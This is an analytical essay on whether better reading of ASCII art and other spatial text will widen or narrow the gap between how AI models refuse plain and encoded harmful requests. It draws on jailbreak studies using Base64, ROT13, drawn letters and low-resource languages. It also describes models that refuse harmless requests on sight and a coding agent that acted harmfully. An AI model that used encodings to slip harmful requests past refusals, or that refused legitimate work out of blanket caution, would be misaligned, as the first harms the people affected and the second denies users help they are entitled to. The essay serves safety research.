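# Will better spatial reasoning in language models close or widen safety gaps on encoded text?

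## Text that must be seen to be read, and how models learn to refuse

Developers train large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to decline harmful requests. Most such requests arrive in ordinary sentences, but the same request can also come in a cipher or as large letters drawn with keyboard characters, and a model may work out what it says and still not treat it like the plain version. The question here is how that weakness changes as models get better at reading spatially arranged text, whose meaning depends on where characters stand on the page, as in tables, maps, tree diagrams and ASCII art. ASCII art is a picture or large letter built from keyboard characters in fixed-width rows. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, trace it to the 1860s and, on the strict definition, limit it to 95 printable characters.

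### How text reaches a model

A language model receives text as a list of whole numbers, not as the two-dimensional page a person sees. Each number stands for a token, a chunk of characters that the model takes in as one unit. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. A common method is byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. According to the documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer, a token averages about four bytes, or roughly four characters of English, and the word "encoding" will often split into "encod" and "ing".

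This suits prose, where frequent chunks tend to mean something. In ASCII art they don't. The benchmark *ASCIIBench* (2025) describes the characters there as visual primitives, so that a # is closer to a dab of ink than to a letter. Take the word CAT in five rows:

```
#####   ###   #####
#      #   #    #
#      #####    #
#      #   #    #
#####  #   #    #
```

A person sees three letters without counting spaces. The T is a bar with a stem hanging from its middle, and the stem is in column 17 of every row.

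A tokenizer goes about it differently. The code of *bpe_openai*, an open-source library that reproduces two of OpenAI's tokenizers, contains the rules for a first rough split. A run of symbols takes with it at most one space in front and any line break behind, and the leftover spaces form a piece of their own. Applied to the drawing, with · for a space and ↵ for a line break, the rules give this:

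| Row | Pieces | Number of pieces | Place of the T's stem in the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `#####` `··` `·###` `··` `·#####↵` | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | `#` `·····` `·#` `··` `·#` `···` `·#↵` | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | `#` `·····` `·#####` `···` `·#↵` | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | `#` `·····` `·#` `··` `·#` `···` `·#↵` | 7 | 24 |
| 5 | `#####` `·` `·#` `··` `·#` `···` `·#` | 7 | 31 |

Whether a piece becomes one token or several depends on the vocabulary. If each piece is one token, the model gets 31 tokens, and the stem of the T falls at places 5, 12, 17, 24 and 31. The steps are uneven because the crossbar of the A packs five signs into a single token. The tops of the C and the T look identical, but they are different tokens with unrelated numbers because only the T's has a space before it and a line break after it. Another tokenizer could split the same drawing differently, since OpenAI's *How to count tokens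 with Tiktoken* mentions that encodings vary in how they group spaces.

The problem also affects text other than drawn letters. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) describes a vertical line of | signs running through ordinary text, where the tokens around the line change from row to row with the neighbouring words. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows that in text maps like those game-playing programs use, several objects can end up inside one token, which hides their row and column. Jia and colleagues count 13 tokens in a small drawn dog and suspect that splitting the drawing into tokens destroys its vertical coherence.

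Byte pair encoding is reversible, so the sequence still contains everything needed to rebuild the grid, and "destroys" is a little strong. A token's row is the number of line breaks before it, and its column is the total length of the tokens since the last line break. The model has to work out both numbers because neither comes with the input.

Some models do part of this. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it decided where to break lines in fixed-width prose. They found components that add up the estimated lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Over lines of up to 150 characters, a readout from an early layer had a typical error of about five characters, and the count grew less precise further along the line. Five columns is the width of a whole letter in the drawing above, though the error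 should be smaller on lines that short. Some symbols also disrupt the count. When the researchers inserted @@, which marks positions in programmers' change logs, some of the counting components focused on it instead of on the line break. Pairs such as || and >> also disrupted the model's line breaking, and ASCII art is full of symbols like these.

A model that knew the columns would still have to compare rows. Models commonly track a token's position in a single sequence. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that to find the matching token in the row above, such a model must look back by a distance that depends on the row's length. The paper proposes giving every token a row number and a column number, counted from line breaks. Small models trained this way copied long strings far more exactly. But the column numbers count tokens, so the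 stem of the T in the CAT drawing would get column numbers 5, 7, 5, 7 and 7. The scheme ought to help more with neat lists than with drawn letters.

It is unclear how much of models' difficulty with layout comes from the tokenizer. Both Chong and Jia et al. offer the tokenizer explanation as a conjecture. The closest thing to an experiment is in *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which quarter of a grid of dots held an X. With spaces between the dots, OpenAI's tokenizer made one token of each dot and the space after it. Without the spaces, it put up to 32 dots into one token, and accuracy improved, although the two grids show a person the same thing. This result fits the tokenizer explanation but doesn't settle it, because the models are old by now and a grid without spaces is also shorter, which may have helped.

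Language models can recognize some of what text drawings depict. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, describes an internal feature, a pattern of activity that tracks one concept, which responded to the eyes of an ASCII face, to eyes in the code of a computer drawing, and to prose about eyes in several languages. The feature did not respond to an @ sign alone; the top of the head had to come first. The response disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face. If a drawn eye and the word "eye" can activate the same feature in a model, a drawn word could in principle activate whatever the model's refusals depend on, though the notes do not test this.

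### Drawn letters are a different problem from ciphers

An encoding is any reversible rewriting of a message into another form. Spatial encodings, such as drawn letters, grids and diagrams, require the reader to relate marks on different rows. Sequential encodings keep the message in a line. For example, shifting each letter of CAT one place along the alphabet gives DBU. Base64, a standard way of writing computer data with 64 printable characters, turns CAT into Q0FU. Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with one of nearly the same shape, such as a Cyrillic А for a Latin A.

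A model can decode any of these ciphers by working from left to right, without tracking how characters line up vertically. It could therefore become very good at ciphers while remaining very bad at reading ASCII art, or the reverse.

Most of the safety evidence concerns sequential encodings rather than the spatial ones at issue here. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. The encodings it names, including look-alike characters, Base64 and mathematical bold letters, are all sequential, and only one attack paper in its reference list has ASCII art in its title. Such findings can show how a model's refusals react to strange-looking text, but they are much weaker evidence of how refusals will change as spatial reading improves, because reading sequential encodings is a different skill.

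### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token across an enormous and varied body of text, which includes program code, tables, some Base64 and, as *ASCIIBench* notes, ASCII art. The pretrained model can continue almost any sort of document but does not consistently decline requests. Safety training comes later, uses a smaller and narrower set of data, and teaches the model to decline harmful requests while answering others.

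The training of Tülu 3, an open model with a published recipe, illustrates the steps. The model first imitates example answers. It then receives pairs of answers to the same request and shifts towards the one that people or another model preferred. Finally, it is rewarded for correct answers to problems that a program can check, as in mathematics. A model trained only on harmful requests might learn to refuse whenever it sees an alarming word. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Tülu 3 training mix includes harmless requests as a contrast to prevent this, so the model learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples of both.

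The examples that teach models to refuse are probably mostly in ordinary prose. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) built an influential explanation on this point in *Jailbroken*. They observed that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time, could follow requests in Base64 and would answer some that they refused in plain English. They attributed this to mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. The model learned Base64 in pretraining but was never shown a refusal in Base64, so it answers as it would any other request. Wei and colleagues also warned that scale could make the mismatch worse.

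Part of this explanation is inferred, because Wei and colleagues studied commercial models from the outside and could say only that safety training "likely" lacked such unnatural inputs. A developer that has since added encoded examples to its safety data would have narrowed the mismatch for at least those encodings, but it is unclear how far that would carry over to others.

The explanation applies to drawn letters only if safety training does not cover them and the model can read them. The first condition is plausible, but the second has been only partly true. If a model detects only scattered # signs, it has no reading ability for its safety training to lag behind. Better spatial reasoning would provide that ability. The disagreement is over whether refusals would carry over too, since a model that has fully recovered the word CAT from the drawing might then treat it like the typed word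 and refuse the same requests.

### Good judgement and blanket refusal can look the same

To test this, researchers have to measure reading and refusing separately. Decoding ability is the share of encoded messages whose content a model recovers correctly. Attack benchmarks usually measure only how often a model refuses harmful encoded requests. Zhang and colleagues object that this rate doesn't show whether the model recognised the harm or was engaging in blanket refusal, which means refusing everything in an unusual format regardless of content.

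Their remedy is to send harmless requests through the same encoding. The harmless set has to match the harmful one by theme, or the model might only be reacting to the subject. They then compute the harm gap:

*harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests, in the same format*

A model with perfect judgement would have a harm gap of 100 points, and one that refuses at random would have a gap of about zero. The encoding-based safety gap is the harm gap in plain text minus the harm gap in encoded text. It measures how much less reliably a model separates harmful from harmless requests once they are encoded.

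Four invented models show why all the columns matter. In plain text each of them refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 85 points. With the same requests in drawn letters they part ways:

| Invented model | Messages decoded | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap, encoded | Encoding-based safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 15% | 80 points | 5 points |
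| B | 90% | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 85 points |
| C | 0% | 95% | 95% | undefined | undefined |
| D | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 85 points |

A, B and C get the same excellent score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, but only A deserves it. B can read the drawings but refuses nearly all the requests in them, including a harmless one for a soup recipe.

C has the same refusal rates as B, but for a different reason. It cannot read the drawings at all, so its "refusals" may be little more than confusion. Zhang and colleagues found that an automatic judge that checks for non-compliance will count a reply that merely repeats the encoded text as a refusal. When a model decodes nothing, they record a failure to read and leave the harm gap undefined, because there was no judgement to measure. Wei and colleagues had earlier dealt with a similar problem by labelling an answer "unclear"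 when the model did not understand the request.

D is the dangerous model because it reads the drawings as well as A does and answers nearly everything, yet its harm gap and safety gap are identical to B's. The harm gap shows that refusals have stopped following meaning, but not whether the model has started refusing too much or too little, so the two refusal rates must be reported with it. They matter even more when comparing an older model with its successor. If a developer replaced B with A, the harmful-request score would stay at 95% and a typical benchmark would show no change, although the safety gap had shrunk from 85 points to 5. A move from C to D would show up immediately as a sharp drop in refusals, because the model had learned to read the drawings.

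## Three predictions: the gap widens, closes, or widens and then closes

Suppose model C, a hypothetical model that cannot read drawn letters, learns to read them. It could become D, which reads the drawings and answers nearly everything in them, or A, which refuses roughly what it would refuse in plain text. Wei and colleagues expect something like D unless developers change their safety training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes the case for something like A. The model could also become D first and A later, in which case both predictions would be right at different times.

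### The case that the gap widens

A larger model with more pretraining learns to read and write text in more forms, intended or not. Wei and colleagues argue that size alone doesn't guarantee that its refusals will extend to every new form. Forms can also be combined, so the number of cases where a refusal could fail grows faster than the number of abilities.

Their evidence comes from comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, two OpenAI models from early 2023. They sent each model 32 harmful requests, in plain text and in many altered forms, and labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. They also put one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", into the same forms to check that each model could follow them.

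| Model and format | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear | Harmless question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain text | 3% | 97% | 0% | yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% | no |
| GPT-4, plain text | 3% | 94% | 3% | yes |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% | yes |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly read Base64, so it rarely gave a harmful answer in it. GPT-4 read it every time and answered about a third of the harmful requests. Yet OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was generally much less likely than its predecessor to respond to disallowed requests.

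The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Wei and colleagues also presented Base64 requests in other ways, and in two of these GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 9% and 16% of the requests. With 32 requests, 9% is three harmful answers, compared with one when the requests were in plain text. OpenAI also changed the safety training between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so scale is not the only difference between them. And some weaknesses shrank. With one popular role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of the requests and GPT-4 to 75%. So the result supports the fairly specific claim that new weaknesses appear where a model needs a new ability to understand the request.

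As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A mechanism that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. They point out that people who label training examples may also struggle with obfuscated text unless they have help. A filter weaker than the model has the same problem. For a model's own refusals, parity would mean that safety training either covers every kind of text the model can read or reliably generalizes to the kinds it doesn't cover.

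Training against one known weakness at a time does not achieve this. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, gave no harmful answers to any of the role-play prompts, but it still answered 38% of the requests in Base64. It became safer in role play by refusing too much, failing even the harmless unicorn question under some of those prompts, and this did not make it safer in other formats.

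The warning about scale therefore applies only if developers do not extend safety training to broader domains. If a developer did extend it, the prediction could fail, but that would not refute the argument behind it.

Nate Soares described a broader version of the worry in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that many different training tasks teach a system to think accurately, because this helps with nearly all of them, but no similar pressure moves its goals towards those its developers intended. He therefore expects abilities to generalize further than alignment. He compares this to human evolution, in which people became clever enough to understand reproductive fitness but kept pursuing other things, such as the enjoyment of food, and invented condoms.

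For drawn letters, the argument would be that a model gets better at reading tables and maps for many reasons, none of which makes it refuse more carefully. But Soares is writing about systems that can master whole sciences and act on the world, and says that better scores on present-day alignment tests would not count as evidence against the view. Results on encoded text therefore can't do much to confirm or refute it.

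*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives, offers a more recent parallel. The best models reached 4.41 on comprehension, but none scored above 3.08 on avoiding harm. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the harm score, where higher is safer, by 0.09. The benchmark doesn't involve encodings, and giving a safe answer to a delicate question is a different task from declining a dangerous one. But the results do show that current models can still comprehend well without being equally safe.

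### The case that the gap closes

A model that can decode a request can also judge it. OpenAI supports this with a transcript from o1, a reasoning model trained to consult written safety policies before it answers. A user wrote in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that CAT becomes PNG. The user asked how to take payments that the police could not trace and told the model not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request into English in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and declined.

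In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13, and 62% of its replies to harmful ROT13 requests were unclear. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow it. OpenAI's o1 could do so before GPT-5 arrived, and at least in this transcript, it also refused.

The transcript also suggests why better reading might help with any encoding. Once the model has written the decoded request into its reasoning, the request is in English, which safety training covers best. The model can then react as usual, even if it has never seen a refusal in ROT13 or in drawn letters. OpenAI concludes more generally that "improvements in capabilities can be leveraged to improve safety".

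But OpenAI chose the transcript, and one refusal doesn't show how often the model refuses. Wei and colleagues had already published a similar exchange from 2023, in which GPT-4 decoded a Base64 request about money laundering, repeated it in English and declined. Yet the same GPT-4 gave harmful answers to a third of the requests in the table above. The English copy also helps only if the model writes one. A model that reads drawn letters fluently might go straight from the drawing to the answer, as people do with print, and it would then have to refuse based on the drawing itself.

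### Does reading cause the failures, or failing to read?

In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that ASCII art could lead five models, including GPT-4 and versions of Claude and Gemini, to behave in ways their safety training was meant to prevent. They attribute this to the models' poor recognition of ASCII art, whereas Wei and colleagues attribute similar failures with Base64 to the models' ability to read it. Better spatial reasoning would improve safety if Jiang and colleagues are right about the cause, but it would be a hazard if the explanation for Base64 also applies to drawings.

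Neither failing to read a request nor reading it well can be the whole cause of the safety gap. A model that can't read a request can't answer it usefully, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. And models refuse most reliably in plain English, which they read best.

The two can fit together if understanding comes in degrees. Partial comprehension means understanding an encoded request well enough to act on it but not well enough to recognise it as harmful. Someone with school French might follow a recipe but miss the warning for people with nut allergies. Similarly, a model that makes out most of a drawn message could answer it without recognising the harm. On this account, poor reading causes harmful answers only when the model still understands enough of the request to act on it.

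The third prediction is therefore that the gap widens as models begin to partly understand encoded requests and closes as they come to understand them fully. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, which peaked at middling difficulty. When the model reasoned before answering, the peak was higher and came at a greater difficulty.

Both groups may have been right about their own encodings. GPT-4 read Base64 reliably in 2023, while the models in *ArtPrompt* struggled with drawn letters, so one model can be at different stages of the same progression for ciphers and for drawings.

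To test these explanations, researchers could train a model that reads ASCII art badly on more ASCII art, all of it harmless, and compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra training on unrelated harmless text. The model trained on ASCII art should give fewer harmful answers to requests written in ASCII art if poor reading causes those answers, and more if the cause is reading ability that outruns safety training. If the danger peaks at an intermediate level of reading ability, the result depends on where the model started, so researchers would have to test it at several points during the extra training.

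### One formula for all three predictions

For a harmful request in a given encoding, let the exposure E be the average usefulness of the model's reply to the person asking, from 0 for no help to 1 for an answer as good as the model would give if it complied in plain text. Then

*E = d(1 − b)(1 − s)q*

where

- d is the chance that the model decodes the request;
- b is the chance that it refuses on appearance alone;
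- s is the chance that, having decoded the request, it recognises the harm and declines;
- q is the usefulness of the answer if it gives one.

Each factor represents a step that must happen before the request does any damage, so exposure is zero if any factor is zero. Multiplying the factors is exact only if each one covers just the requests that got through the earlier steps. For example, s must cover only decoded requests that the model has not already refused for looking odd. The decoding chance d must also include requests that the model gets partly wrong but understands well enough to act on. Counting only perfect transcriptions would miss these requests, which matter most to the third prediction.

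Now let the model become more capable, and write d′ and s′ for the rates at which d and s change as it does. If b and q stay fixed, (1 − b)q is a constant, k, and E = k·d(1 − s). The product rule gives

*E′ = k[d′(1 − s) − d·s′]*

which is positive when d′(1 − s) is larger than d·s′. Dividing both by d(1 − s), exposure rises as long as

*d′/d > s′/(1 − s)*

The left side is the proportional growth rate of decoding. On the right, 1 − s is the share of decoded requests that the model's judgement fails to catch, and s′/(1 − s) is the proportional rate at which that share shrinks. Better reading makes the model more dangerous whenever the first rate exceeds the second.

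These invented numbers, with b = 0 and q = 1, follow a model through three stages:

| Stage | Decodes (d) | Recognises harm and declines (s) | Slips through (1 − s) | Exposure (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

From the early to the middle stage, decoding becomes 12 times as likely, while the share that slips through falls only from 90% to 70%. Exposure therefore rises about ninefold, even though the model's judgement has improved. From the middle to the late stage, decoding has little room to improve and becomes only 58% more likely. The share that slips through falls to a seventh of its middle-stage level, so exposure drops by more than three quarters.

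Because d can't exceed 1, its proportional growth must eventually fade. From then on, the gap depends almost entirely on s. Exposure falls if s keeps rising and stays near its maximum if s stalls.

The late model is still more exposed than the early one. To get back to 0.045 while decoding 95% of requests, it would need an s slightly above 0.95. The invented models A to D refused 95% of harmful requests in plain text, so their exposure there is 0.05 if their answers to the rest are fully useful. By that standard, the late model is about twice as exposed in drawn letters as in typed text, so the gap has narrowed a lot but hasn't closed.

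Parity is also less reassuring if it only means that judgement improves at the same pace as reading. If s equals d throughout, exposure is d(1 − d), which rises to a peak of 0.25 when the model decodes half of all requests, then falls. To keep exposure low throughout, judgement has to be good from the first request the model decodes. If s is 0.95 from the start, exposure never goes above 0.05, however well the model reads.

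### How judgement has moved with comprehension so far

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 gives a rough first estimate of s. If we count unclear replies as failures to decode and ignore refusals based on appearance, GPT-3.5 Turbo decoded 3 of the 32 Base64 requests and answered one of them, while GPT-4 decoded all 32 and answered 11. The share decoded, d, rose from 0.09 to 1, while the share of those that slipped through, s, stayed at about a third. This fits the widening prediction, in which reading improves and judgement stays the same. But the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo rests on three replies, so its true s could have been almost anything.

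Languages with little training text also provide evidence, because models read them less well than English. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports how often GPT-4 gave a relevant reply to a harmful request, which roughly corresponds to d in the formula. It also reports the share of those replies that were harmful, which roughly corresponds to 1 − s.

| | Relevant replies | Harmful share of relevant replies | Product |
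|---|---|---|---|
| Nine languages with much training text | 98–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Nine languages with little training text | 65–82% | 25–38% | 18–27% |

Here exposure is far lower where comprehension is better. That fits both the prediction that the gap closes and the later stage of the prediction that it widens and then closes. Comprehension was at least 65% in all nine poorly covered languages, so the figures don't cover the lower levels where better reading might make things worse. Languages with plenty of text also tend to have more safety examples, and the table can't separate the effect of those examples from that of comprehension.

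A further experiment by Shen and colleagues offers a little evidence on this. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on translations of one set of safety data. The share of harmful responses fell from 77.4% to 57.4% across five well-covered languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% across five poorly covered ones. They conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining. If so, safety training works better in a language the model already knows well, and better reading of drawn letters might likewise make it easier to teach refusals for text written that way, though developers would still have to do that training.

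Judgement depends on more than comprehension. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of them were less safe in English than in the languages with little training text. The Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this difference, because a check of Grok's replies found it in only 2.2% of cases. Many of the 61 configurations are one model at different sampling settings, and all 16 Grok configurations are among the 22, so this is a pattern in a few model families and not a general reversal. Still, it shows that a model doesn't always judge best in whatever it reads best.

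s also depends on both recognising harm and acting on it, and a model can do the first without the second. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-covered languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in the least covered. In the well-covered languages, a pattern of activity inside the models separated harmful from harmless requests. The same pattern separated them in the other languages, including in many cases where the models failed to refuse, but it was weaker and often seems to have fallen short of the level that leads to a refusal. Strengthening it artificially restored many of the refusals, though some harmful requests still got through.

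So s is the chance that the model recognises the harm times the chance that it declines once it has recognised it. A model that recognises 90% of harmful drawn requests and declines half of those has an s of only 0.45. Better spatial reasoning could plausibly raise the first chance without changing the second. The second may be easy to improve, at least for natural languages. Aziz and colleagues raised the harm gap in the least covered languages from about 34 points to 54.5, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language and without retraining the model itself.

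Coding agents, which are models that carry out software tasks by themselves, show how the gap can widen as models improve. *SABER* (2026) tested them on work where a careless action does damage. DeepSeek-V3 failed to find any workable path in 26.1% of cases and acted harmfully in 72.4%. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in 13.8% and acted harmfully in 79.6%. If no case counts as both, the harmful share of the cases where the agent could act fell from about 98% to 92%. Total harm still rose because the model's judgement improved only slightly while its competence improved more. *SABER* also found that the stronger models sometimes recognised a risk only after the damage was done. An agent deleting files is very different from a chatbot reading drawn letters, but total harm can rise in the same way in both cases.

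### Refusing on sight, and giving better answers

The derivation held b and q fixed, but both will change in real models. A higher b lowers exposure without any improvement in judgement. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the harm gap, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests in look-alike characters and 99% of harmless ones. Its exposure on those requests was close to zero, but it was also nearly useless for them.

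The harm gap makes the difference visible. Let f be the chance that a model wrongly declines a harmless request after decoding it. If refusal on appearance is equally likely for both kinds of request, then among decoded requests the model refuses b + (1 − b)s of the harmful ones and b + (1 − b)f of the harmless ones. Subtracting gives

*harm gap = (1 − b)(s − f)*

Raising b lowers both exposure and the harm gap. Raising s lowers exposure but increases the harm gap, provided f doesn't rise with it. Invented model B illustrates a very high b.

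The usefulness of the answers, q, is probably rising, which makes the widening prediction more serious than the three stages suggest. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy Anthropic's models lost on science questions under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which involved ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. If that difference were entirely a change in q, exposure would rise by a factor of about 1.4 with d and s held constant. But Zhu and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 failed on some ciphers because it couldn't decode them. That part of the difference is a change in d, and counting it under q as well would count it twice.

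With all four factors free to move, exposure rises when

*d′/d + q′/q > s′/(1 − s) + b′/(1 − b)*

Better reading and better answers push it up, and better judgement and blunter refusals push it down.

### What would count against each prediction

The three predictions agree that d will rise. They differ about s, so that is where evidence could tell them apart.

| Prediction | What has to be true of s | What would count against it |
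|---|---|---|
| The gap widens | It stays well below its plain-text level as d rises, unless developers extend safety training to the encoding | A model reads an encoding almost perfectly, has had no safety training in it, and still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones as it does in plain text |
| The gap closes | It is close to its plain-text level for whatever the model can decode | A model writes out the harmful request correctly and answers it anyway, often and in successive generations |
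| The gap widens, then closes | It lags behind d at first and catches up later | Harmful answers do not increase at middling levels of d, or s stays low long after d has levelled off near 1 |

Commercial models are poorly suited to testing the widening prediction because their safety data is secret. Open models such as Tülu 3 are better suited, but they are smaller and may not read drawn letters well enough for the test to be informative.

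The widening prediction and the third prediction look identical until d levels off. Researchers who stop at the middle stage would find exposure rising steeply and could easily conclude that it will keep rising. If they start late, they would see only the fall and miss the earlier peak. To tell the two predictions apart, they need to test the same encoding and the same matched requests on a series of models, from ones that can barely read the encoding to ones that read it fluently, and measure d and the two refusal rates for each.

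## How well models read pictures and letters made of characters

All three predictions assume that d, the chance that a model decodes a request, will rise. For spatially arranged text, the increase so far depends heavily on what the text shows. By November 2026, the best models solved nearly every puzzle in a well-known series of grid tests, but in an April 2026 study, GPT-5.2 and its rivals could not read a single string of drawn letters. The letter and picture scores below come from models that received the drawing as typed characters. Most models do better with an image of it.

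### Drawn letters

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called the Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC) in early 2024. One part has 8,424 drawings of a single letter or digit, in 36 classes. The other has 8,000 drawings of strings two to four characters long, in ten fonts. The stricter of its two measures counts an answer only if the whole string is right.

GPT-4 correctly named 25.19% of the single characters, compared with about 2.8% for guessing among 36 classes. It named 3.26% of the strings. Llama 2's score on single characters rose from 1.01% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size) to 10.04% with 70 billion. These scores date from early 2024, and developers have since replaced the models.

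The drop from 25% to 3% is roughly what multiplication predicts. If a model reads each character correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it reads a string of n characters with probability

*d = pⁿ*

For GPT-4 that gives 6.3% for two characters and 0.4% for four, and the measured 3.26% lies in between. Differentiating gives

*d′/d = n · p′/p*

so the proportional growth of d is n times that of p. For a five-letter word the effect is large:

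| Letters read correctly | Five-letter words read correctly |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

A model's score on single letters could therefore rise slowly for years before its score on words rises sharply. Fast proportional growth in d raises exposure, and drawn words make such growth likely. But real words are easier than the table implies. A reader who makes out C and T in a sentence about pets can guess the A, so a model may understand a drawn message well before it can transcribe one.

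No one appears to have rerun ViTC on newer models. The closest test is Chong's from April 2026, which examined whether letters drawn with characters could be used to tell people from bots on websites. Chong generated 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 fonts. Every model scored 0% on exact matches. The similarity between the model's answer and the true string was 12.50% for GPT-5.2, 19.17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39.38% for Gemini 3 Flash.

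A model could score zero here and still read many of the characters. One that read half of them would get a whole string right about once in 600 attempts, so it could easily get none right in 500. The similarity scores are more informative, though two unrelated strings of this length will often share a character or two in the same order. GPT-5.2 may have done little better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Flash probably read some of the characters.

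Chong's test is also much harder than ViTC. Fifteen drawn letters make very wide rows, and because the string is random, a model can't use context to work out an unclear letter. Chong told the models to output only the answer, and GPT-5.2 took 2.2 seconds on average, which suggests that it reasoned very little. Chong tried the highest reasoning settings on only one drawing, a simple one. GPT-5.2 failed, and Gemini 3 Pro spent more than 145 seconds on it and got one character right. Chong did not measure how well people read these strings, and the models are now at least a generation old.

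### Drawn pictures

Recognising a drawing of a cat and reading the drawn word CAT are different skills, and researchers have measured the first much more thoroughly. For ASCIIEval, Jia and colleagues collected 3,526 drawings of 359 concepts, all by human artists. Annotators deleted words from the drawings and threw out ambiguous drawings, such as cats that could pass for rats. The model chooses among four answers, and the wrong answers come from the same group as the right one, so it may have to tell a cat from three other animals. The final score is an average over concepts, because one concept has 170 drawings and others have only one.

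Guessing gives 25%. Three people, each working through 100 drawings, scored 100%, 98% and 97%, an average of 98.33%.

With four choices, a raw score overstates how many drawings weak models recognise, because they get some right by guessing. If a model recognises a share k of the drawings and guesses at the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25%)/75%. The last column of the table applies this correction.

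| Reader | Version | Score, text only | Share recognised, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 98.33% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 55.90% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 50.65% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 43.40% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 35.94% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 33.49% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31.29% | 8% |

GPT-5 gets more than half of the answers right, but after a correction for guessing it seems to recognise only about two drawings in five. The correction is crude, since a model can also rule out an option or two without knowing what the drawing shows. Jia and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR in 2026, but the newest model they tested is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the scores are weak evidence of the limit today.

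Within a model family, scores rise slowly with size. Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, rose from 27.57% with 7 billion parameters to 29.14% with 14 billion, 31.65% with 32 billion and 33.20% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1 rose from 27.22% with 8 billion to 32.31% with 405 billion. Qwen2.5 gained between five and six points from a tenfold increase in size. At that rate, it would need nearly twelve more tenfold increases to match people, which would make it too large to build. The trend doesn't hold between families. Google's Gemma 3, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 35.65%, higher than the largest Llama.

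Commercial models improved much faster than open models from one generation to the next. Gemini gained 17 points between versions 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's models gained 12.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Open models barely improved over a similar period, and at 32 billion parameters Qwen3 scored slightly below Qwen2.5. Size alone probably doesn't explain the commercial models' gains, and reasoning may have contributed. The prompt asked for the letter of the answer directly, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before they reply. Claude Opus 4 does so only when a user switches reasoning on, which may partly explain its low score.

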